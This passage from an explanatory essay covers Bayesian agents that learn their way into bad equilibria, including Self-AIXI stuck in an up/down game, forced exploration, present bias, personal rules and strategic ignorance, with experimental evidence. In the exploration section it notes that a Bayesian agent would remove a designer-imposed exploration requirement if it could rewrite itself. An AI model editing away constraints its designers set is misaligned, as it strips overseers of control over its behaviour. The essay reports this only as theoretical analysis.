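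The teacher can settle on either act because, for each act, a single hypothesis fits best and clearly favours that act. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that such equilibria are stable, meaning that an agent who starts with suitable beliefs is very likely to end up in them. They prove a stronger result for agents who, like the teacher, think their acts don't affect what they observe. She has some chance of ending up in each equilibrium whatever her initial credences, as long as she doesn't rule out any success rates at the outset.

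### An overconfident agent who learns to do worse

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, examine a case in which learning leads an agent away from a good choice. One of their examples is a team member who overrates himself. Say that he leads the team, and that its average output follows a simple version of their formula:

output = his ability + his colleagues' ability − ½ × (gap between the amount he delegates and his colleagues' ability)

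His ability and his colleagues' ability are both 10, but he is certain that his own is 11. He begins by delegating the right amount, 10. He expects an output of 21 and gets 20. Since he is certain of his own ability, he concludes that his colleagues are worse than he thought, and delegates less. Output falls, which he takes as more evidence against them. The table shows what happens if he delegates each amount long enough to learn the average output before drawing conclusions.

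| Stage | Amount he delegates | Average output | Ability he infers for his colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 9.33 |
| 2 | 9.33 | 19.67 | 8.89 |
| 3 | 8.89 | 19.44 | 8.59 |
| 4 | 8.59 | 19.30 | 8.40 |
| Eventually | 8 | 19 | 8 |

At the end, he expects an output of 11 + 8 = 19 and gets it, so nothing surprises him any more. Heidhues and colleagues show that his beliefs would also pass a statistical test that compares the random variation he thinks he sees with the true variation.

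He ends up further from the truth when mistakes reduce output more. If delegating the wrong amount lowered output by 0.8 times the gap instead of half, he would come to rate his colleagues at 5 and output would fall to 16. A leader who underrated himself by 1 would do much less harm. Output would at first be better than he expected, so he would overrate his colleagues and delegate too much. But the resulting drop in output would partly correct his opinion of them, and if the loss were half the gap, as in the original formula, output would settle at 19.67.

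Overconfidence would do no lasting harm if output depended only on the leader's effort and the team's total ability. He would still divide the credit wrongly, but he would get the total right and choose his effort accordingly.

The agent's certainty about his own ability may seem artificial, so Heidhues and colleagues also consider an agent who starts out unsure of his ability but views his contribution too favourably. He becomes overconfident and reaches the same false belief about everything else.

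Good's theorem does not protect this leader, because it concerns what he expects by his own credences. Those credences imply that watching his results and adjusting to them is worthwhile, so he would choose to continue. But in fact he would have produced 20 every time if he had never looked at his results.

### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work applies the same question to Bayesian agents that learn about their own behaviour. One such agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its later actions from its past ones and chooses the next action that looks best given that prediction, rather than planning its whole future. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people also plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

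One might expect such an agent to improve steadily. Once it has learned to predict its own improved choices, it can build further improvements on them. Elliot Catt and colleagues, who proposed Self-AIXI in 2023, argued that it would eventually plan as well as AIXI, under a condition that they expected any reasonable prior to satisfy. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this with an environment in which the agent goes up or down each round:

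- Going up pays 0.85 if the agent has never gone down, and nothing otherwise.
- Going down pays nothing the first time, then 1 for each further round in an unbroken run.

Suppose the agent values each round 90 per cent as much as the one before, on a scale where getting 1 forever is worth 1. Always going up is worth 0.85 and always going down is worth 0.9. But if the agent has always gone up, it expects to go up next time too. Going down once and then up would bring nothing for two rounds, so it is worth at most 0.81, even if the agent got 1 in every later round. So the agent goes up, as it predicted, and gets 0.85 a round forever when it could soon have been getting 1.

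This agent is in an equilibrium with itself even though it forgets nothing, knows the reward for each act and predicts itself correctly. Looking a fixed number of rounds further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because Meulemans and colleagues can construct a similar environment for any such number. However, their proof uses a specially chosen prior, which favours the true environment and the prediction that the agent will go up. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, independently pointed to the same failure without a rigorous proof. An agent that looks further and further ahead over time does escape, in the sense that its policy becomes nearly optimal by its own beliefs.

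But the agent's beliefs may still be wrong about actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policy, however poor, is the best response to some beliefs that the agent's experience will never contradict. Such false beliefs do less damage in repeated games where players know their own payoffs and see every move. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in these games behave as they would in some ordinary equilibrium based on true beliefs. This guarantee no longer holds when players must also learn their own payoffs.

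Evidential reasoning can help these agents, but only with a suitable prior. In another of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two agents that reason alike repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each caring only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent starts with some credence that the other is its copy, and otherwise treats the other as independent. Suppose each agent gives an independent player a 0.1 chance of defecting forever.

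If both keep defecting, each becomes more confident that the other is a copy, and cooperation becomes worthwhile once that credence passes one half. An agent whose credence starts at 0.12 would approach 0.58 if the defection continued, so it eventually cooperates. An agent that starts at 0.05 can only approach 0.34, because some independent players would also defect forever. Two agents that start at 0.05 therefore never stop defecting, although each would cooperate if it knew how alike they were.

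### Making the agent explore

An obvious remedy is to make the agent sometimes try acts that look bad. If the short-sighted agent took the option it thought worse on a random 5 per cent of days, it would eventually learn that the untried option succeeds 80 per cent of the time. After that, it would still take the safe option on 5 per cent of days, which would lower its average daily payoff by 0.0175.

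The agent can reduce this loss by exploring less over time, but it mustn't stop too soon. If it explores on day t with probability 1/t, it will explore only about ten times in the first 10,000 days, but it will never stop. With probability 1/t², it would explore fewer than two times on average in its whole life, and could easily stay stuck.

Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration to AIXI, or making it optimistic about what it hasn't tried. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with the frightening prior would ignore its fear about one time in eleven. If the fear was groundless, the agent would find out, but if the fear was correct, it would lose everything from then on.

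A Bayesian agent may not want to be forced to explore. The patient agent has already taken into account what it could learn from another trial, and after two failures it expects to lose more from the trial than it would gain. It therefore considers forced exploration a waste, and would remove the requirement if it could rewrite itself. It has a reason to keep exploring only if it suspects that its prior is inadequate, and Demski thinks a Bayesian might suspect this.

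*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) makes Self-AIXI explore at random a small fraction of the time. It shows, without the original argument's unjustified assumptions, that the agent then behaves almost optimally in the long run. In the game of up and down, for example, a single random step down would end the payments for going up and make going down again clearly the better choice. But long-run optimality only means doing well from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't rule out irreversible damage along the way.

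Random exploration would also help a holidaymaker who could look at his plane ticket before booking a hotel. Eventually he would book a flight to Athens by chance. In March he would see the ticket, book a hotel there, and discover that he had been wrong to be pessimistic about himself.

Further learning doesn't help the forgetful man. Suppose he books Athens at random 10 per cent of the time, separately for the flight and the hotel, and otherwise books Berlin. He then books both in Athens on only one trip in a hundred. When he chooses a hotel, Athens is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and Berlin 0.9. Experience teaches him these values correctly, so he has good reason to keep choosing Berlin unless he explores more than a third of the time.

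Exploration can also fail when someone predicts it. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski considers an agent that repeatedly faces a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box always holds $100. A perfect predictor puts $1,000 in the large box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing both full.

The agent therefore never sees what happens when it takes both full boxes, so it can believe anything about the result. If it expects a disaster, it takes only the large box and gets $1,000 every time. If it expects something wonderful, it would take both, so the predictor leaves the large box empty and the agent gets $100. Nothing it observes will correct either belief. Random exploration doesn't help if the predictor foresees that too, because the large box will be empty whenever the agent is about to explore by taking both.

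An agent could also explore by refusing to do anything it was almost certain it would do, but this makes things worse. When it saw the large box full, it would be certain that it would take only that box, since the predictor is never wrong. The rule would then force it to take both. The predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty, so the agent would never get the $1,000.

Demski thinks the agent may already have the information it needs. It could work out what it would do if it saw a full box, and notice that the large box is empty whenever the agent would have taken both. It could then learn what it loses by that choice without ever making it. Demski hasn't found a working algorithm that learns this way.

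## Self-control in Bayesian agents whose preferences change over time

The forgetful holidaymaker wants the same holiday in March as he did in January. A dieter may have a harder time, because he may want pizza more at lunch than he did at breakfast. Each of his successive selves can reason perfectly and still have different preferences from the previous self.

### Present bias

Economists usually describe such changes with a formula that Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson later applied to self-control. In the version that O'Donoghue and Rabin use in *Doing It Now or Later*, a person in period t values the present and future at:

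uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

Each u is how well off she is in that period, δ measures her ordinary patience, and β measures her present bias. If β is less than 1, she gives everything later less weight relative to the present than she would have if she had compared the same dates from further away.

Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is 1. In February, a person would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, because both are in the future and she discounts them equally. On 1 April the seven hours are immediate and count in full, while the eight count as only 6.4, so she puts the work off.

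Strotz and Pollak distinguished naive people, who believe that their later selves will share their present priorities, from sophisticated people, who know that their preferences will change over time.

Foresight can make self-control problems worse. Suppose a woman has a bottle of wine that improves with age. Drinking it is worth 3 this year, 5 next year and 8 the year after, and her β is 1/2. This year she would like to save it until the end, since half of 8 is 4, which is more than 3. But next year she will prefer 5 at once to half of 8, and she will drink it. If she is sophisticated, she knows this, so waiting is worth only 2.5 to her, and she drinks the wine now for 3.

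Saving the bottle until the last year would have been better by the standards of every year. This year she values that at 4, compared with 3 for drinking the wine now. Next year she would value it at 4, and in the last year at 8, compared with having nothing left to drink in either year. If she were naive, she would wait this year, wrongly expecting to wait again, and then drink the wine next year, when it is worth 5 instead of 3.

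O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the reward comes first and the cost later, even a tiny present bias can seriously harm sophisticated people, because each expected lapse gives them a reason to lapse a little earlier. When the cost comes first, as with writing a paper, naive people are at risk instead, since they can keep believing they will do it tomorrow.

Unlike the holidaymaker, the wine drinker has no better equilibrium to move to. If she came to expect to wait next year, she would be wrong. She approves of her credences and of how she will revise them, but not of what she will choose. She would therefore give up as much as 1 today to have someone lock the bottle away until the final year, whereas a naive owner would see no need for the lock.

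Foreseeing future temptation can make people either more or less likely to use an addictive product. *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) assumes that past use makes abstaining more painful. Someone has less reason to abstain now if she expects to smoke later regardless, and more reason if she expects that abstaining now will help her resist later. When the temptation stays constant through life, sophisticated people can harm themselves badly by treating addiction as inevitable. When people expect to outgrow the temptation, the serious harm falls on naive people, who start young and never get round to quitting.

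### Lapses as evidence

The psychologist George Ainslie argued that people can resist temptation without locks by treating each choice as a test case for later ones. Suppose the woman will choose between 5 now and 8 a year later ten times, once a year. Considering one choice alone, she prefers the 5, because she values the delayed 8 at half, or 4. But if today's choice settled all ten, drinking early would be worth 5 + ½ × 45 = 27.5 and waiting would be worth ½ × 80 = 40, so she would wait. A personal rule, such as "I never open a bottle early", links the choices in this way.

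It is less clear why breaking the rule once should make her break it again. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, find Ainslie elusive on this point, but think his remarks suggest that people learn about their own willpower. They build a Bayesian model of this idea, which we can illustrate with a smoker over two days.

She is either strong-willed or weak-willed and doesn't know which. If she smokes freely all day, the day is worth 3. If she abstains in the morning but gives in to a craving in the afternoon, it is worth 5. If she resists the craving, she gains 10 but loses 3 to the craving, so the day is worth 7. Temptation distorts these values when she has to choose. In the morning, smoking freely feels worth 6. In the afternoon, the craving feels like a loss of 3 if she is strong-willed and 6 if she is weak-willed.

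On the second morning she will try to abstain only if her credence that she is strong-willed is at least 1/2, because trying is worth 7 to a strong-willed smoker and 5 to a weak-willed one. If she is weak-willed, she will give in that afternoon, since holding out gains her 5 and the craving feels like 6.

She has more to lose on the first day, because if she gives in, she will conclude the next morning that she is weak-willed. She then won't try, and the second day will be worth 3 instead of 5. This raises the benefit of holding out from 5 to 7, which outweighs the craving. A weak-willed smoker who starts with a credence above 1/2 will therefore abstain for the whole first day to protect her opinion of herself.

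The rule works only because her recall is imperfect. In the afternoon she can feel the craving, so she knows which kind of person she is. By the next morning she remembers what she did but not how it felt. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people recalled pain and other strong feelings poorly. She must also have at least an even chance of remembering a lapse, because otherwise the expected loss would be less than 1 and she would give in. This may be why people who write down their lapses tend to have fewer of them.

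The smoker's restraint makes sense even to a causal decision theorist, because what the smoker does today causes what she will believe tomorrow. The holidaymaker, by contrast, had to treat one booking as evidence about another booking that it couldn't affect.

A smoker who already knew how strong her willpower was could try to sustain a rule by resolving to abandon all restraint after a single lapse. Bénabou and Tirole point out that infinitely many such rules are possible, and that after a lapse she could renegotiate with herself and start again. In their model she can't undo a lapse so easily, because it changes what she believes about her willpower.

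### A strict rule and a forgiving one

The same smoker can have a good equilibrium and a bad one. Suppose she has to go to a funeral on the first day, and the craving has a disutility of 6 instead of 3. She will remember that the day was hard, and the second day will be ordinary. Her credence that she is strong-willed is 0.7. If she is weak-willed, she will give in, because the craving feels like 12.

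If she is strong-willed, her choice depends on how she will interpret a lapse. Suppose she will take any lapse as proof that she is weak-willed. Then holding out gains her 5 today and 4 tomorrow, when she will get 7 instead of 3. Together these gains outweigh the discomfort of the craving, so she holds out. Since only weak-willed smokers lapse when they interpret lapses this way, the interpretation is correct.

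Suppose instead that she will excuse a lapse on such a day. Holding out now gains her only 5, so she gives in even if she is strong-willed. Since both kinds of smoker lapse, she learns nothing about her willpower from lapsing, and her forgiving interpretation is correct too. Her credence stays at 0.7, and she tries again in the morning.

| Value of the two days | Strict rule | Forgiving rule |
|---|---|---|
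| If she is strong-willed | 11 | 12 |
| If she is weak-willed | 8 | 10 |

She is better off with the forgiving rule whichever kind of person she is, but under the strict rule she has no reason to make an exception. Bénabou and Tirole compare this strictness to the behaviour of misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, who are so afraid of looking weak to themselves that they restrain themselves even when it harms them. Bénabou and Tirole take no position on whether people can move themselves to the better equilibrium.

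A strong-willed smoker whose credence started below 1/2 couldn't rely on the forgiving rule, because she wouldn't try the next day unless she had proved herself. Lack of confidence therefore makes compulsive behaviour more likely. Difficulty in checking excuses afterwards does too, because weak-willed people then use false excuses, and strong-willed people may respond by refusing all excuses.

### Refusing free information

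A present-biased agent may also have good reason to avoid learning about the world. Suppose someone will offer a woman a drink tomorrow. The pleasure is worth 12, but the later harm to her health will be 9, 21 or 51, depending on a medical condition she may have. She thinks the three levels of harm are equally likely, and she can take a free test tonight to find out which one applies. Her β is again 1/2.

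If she doesn't take the test, she will expect a harm of 27. Tomorrow that will count as 13.5, which is more than the pleasure of 12, so she will abstain. If she takes the test and the harm turns out to be 21, it will count as only 10.5 and she will drink, although tonight she thinks the pleasure isn't worth a harm of 21. The table shows what each possibility contributes to the value of her plans by tonight's standards, leaving out the factor of one half, which tonight applies equally to the pleasure and the harm.

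| | Harm of 9 | Harm of 21 | Harm of 51 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 1 | −3 | −13 | −15 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act by tonight's standards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What she will do after the test | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

Good's theorem compares the third row with the best of the first two, which would make the test worth 1. But she will act as the fourth row describes, so she does better to refuse the test. Most of Good's assumptions hold here, including that she will conditionalize on the result and then do what seems best. The theorem doesn't apply because it also assumes that she will choose by the same utilities she now uses to value the information, which she won't. A naive person would make that assumption about herself and take the test.

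Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person who can learn about such a harm by free sampling but can't commit herself to future choices. In some equilibria, she stops sampling once her credences reach certain values. They prove that all her successive selves are better off in every such equilibrium than in the one where she learns everything.

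Partial information can be better still. If a doctor told the woman only whether the harm was 9 or worse, she would drink if it was 9. Otherwise, she would expect a harm of 36, count it as 18, and abstain. The doctor's advice would therefore be worth the full 1 to her. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* explains why a warning with a cutoff like this can outperform full transparency. But choosing the right cutoff requires knowing the person's present bias precisely.

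Ignorance can sustain effort as well as abstinence. In Bénabou and Tirole's *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), a person who is confident enough to work hard may avoid finding out how able she is, because the news could make her give up. Free information never harms someone who would give up without it.

### Self-images that sustain themselves

People can't always avoid bad news about themselves, but they may be able to forget it. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, suppose that two-thirds of people receive a sign that they have low ability, and that three-quarters of those forget it. Five-sixths of people then remember no bad news. If they know how often people forget, each should have a credence of only 0.4 that they never received any. Most of them overrate themselves a little, and the third of people who received no such sign underrate themselves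 by more, so the average self-assessment is right.

A habit of suppressing bad news can sustain itself. If a person usually suppresses bad news, she won't take remembering none as strong evidence that there was none, so suppressing one more piece carries little risk of making her overconfident. If she is usually honest with herself, she will trust her memory more, and the greater risk of overconfidence gives her a reason to stay honest. The same person may have both equilibria available and get stuck in the worse one.

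A false self-image can also survive in someone who remembers everything he did. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) study people who underestimate their present bias and never revise that estimate. Suppose each hour a student spends at parties lowers his later well-being by 10. He gives later harm a weight of 0.6 but believes he gives it 0.8, so he acts as though the harm were 6 while thinking he is treating it as 8. He remembers how long he stayed but not exactly what drew him there, and he concludes that parties are more fun than he had thought. That belief leads him to stay longer, and he then has to explain the longer stay too.

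Suppose his sense of how much fun a party will be depends half on his opinion of parties in general and half on signs about that particular party. His opinion settles when he overrates parties by 4 an hour. At that point, half of the overestimate, or 2, affects his choices and his unacknowledged bias adds another 2, which together account for the 4. He now behaves as though the downside of an hour were only 4, which is worse than if he had admitted his bias from the start.

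Heidhues and colleagues call such a belief a self-observation equilibrium, because the agent's own conduct gives him no reason to change it. This example has only one such equilibrium, so he isn't failing to coordinate on a better one. He is much like the overconfident team leader who came to underrate his colleagues. He also predicts his own behaviour perfectly as long as his circumstances stay the same. If the later cost rose from 10 to 15, he would expect to respond as though it had risen by 4, but would respond as though it had risen by 3.

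In Kőszegi, Loewenstein and Murooka (2019), in *Fragile Self-Esteem*, two opposite self-images can each sustain themselves. A person judges her ability by the memories that come to mind, and her mood affects which ones do. Suppose half her memories are successes, which count as 1, and half are failures, which count as 0. If her self-esteem is x, the chance of recalling a given memory of value s is proportional to

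1 ÷ (1 + k²(s − x)²)

where k is how much her ability matters to her. Her self-esteem is stable when it equals the average of what she recalls and small disturbances die away. With k at 4, this happens at 0.067 and at 0.933. The accurate value, 0.5, is also a fixed point, but an unstable one. If her self-esteem slipped to 0.4, the memories she recalled would average about 0.34, and it would keep falling. With k at 2 or below, 0.5 is the only fixed point and it is stable, so in this example she sees herself accurately only if she doesn't care too much about the answer.

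This person isn't fully Bayesian, because she treats what she recalls as a fair sample. If she knew how her mood affected which memories she recalled, she could correct for it.

Large decisions can also change the standards by which people judge them. In *Aspiration Traps* (Heifetz and Minelli, 2015), a young woman chooses how much education to get without foreseeing how it will affect her outlook. If she gets none, she will think risky work has a 50% chance of paying off, and she will avoid it. If she gets a little, she will put the chance at 70% and spend about half her time on such work. She won't regret either choice when she judges it by her new outlook, but she will be happier with the education (0.09 on the paper's scale, compared with 0 without it).

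Heifetz and Minelli therefore describe having no education as a trap. But the true chance in their example is 0.5, which makes the educated woman's expected result about −0.09. Whether education frees her from a trap or gives her an illusion depends on whose beliefs we use to judge her life.

### Evidence from people

Kirby and Guastello tested Ainslie's idea in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe. For each participant, they found two sums of money such that the person preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told participants that they would face the same choice on four later dates and could choose differently each time. A third switched to the larger, later sum. When the experimenters suggested that the present choice was the best indication of how they would choose later, 46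 per cent switched, though the sample was too small for this difference to be significant. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 per cent took the larger sums.

A stable, time-consistent preference for the smaller sum can't easily explain the initial reversal. The fact that a third switched freely suggests that people link their choices, but the experiment doesn't show how. Those who switched may have been protecting their self-image, as in the smoker's case, or treating today's choice as evidence about choices it wouldn't influence. Bénabou and Tirole knew of no study that had directly tested the role of self-reputation.

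Other evidence comes from people who restrict their own options. Bénabou and Tirole cite Ariely and Wertenbroch's finding that people voluntarily set themselves deadlines, and field evidence from Ashraf, Karlan and Yin that savers want accounts that commit them to saving. These findings are evidence against complete naivety, since a naive person would see no reason to bind herself. But they aren't evidence of a bad equilibrium, because the wine drinker, who has no better equilibrium, would pay for a lock, and someone stuck in a bad one might too.

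Some people seem to expect that they will show too much restraint. Kivetz and Simonson asked people which prize they would like if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value. When they offered credit towards grocery bills instead of a luxury, 92 per cent took the cash. Those who chose luxuries explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on something sensible, like the rent. Liking massages doesn't explain this choice, because they could have taken the cash and bought one.

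People do avoid free information, but not always for Carrillo and Mariotti's reason. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, Thunström, Nordström and colleagues offered participants restaurant-style meals and free calorie information. 58 per cent ignored the information, and as a result those at risk ate significantly more. The woman in the earlier example refused the medical test to keep herself from drinking, whereas these diners seem to have used ignorance as an excuse to indulge, which Thunström and colleagues attribute to a wish to avoid guilt. The experiment supports a link between self-control and avoiding information, but not the claim that ignorance helps people control themselves.

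Researchers can easily miss mistaken beliefs if they only ask people to predict what they will do. The student at the parties, for example, would predict correctly. A better test is to change the incentives and see whether people foresee how they will respond. Heidhues and colleagues report that experienced payday borrowers in a study by Allcott and colleagues failed this test, which suggests that some people who seem to know themselves have only learned what they do in familiar conditions.

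To identify a bad equilibrium, an experimenter would have to change what people expect of themselves, without changing their incentives or their information about anything else, and see whether their behaviour changed and stayed changed. None of these studies did that. Getting people to behave differently for a few weeks and seeing whether they continue wouldn't be enough, since they might continue out of habit or because they found they liked the change. The experimenter would also need to record people's predictions about themselves throughout, and check that these changed before their behaviour did.
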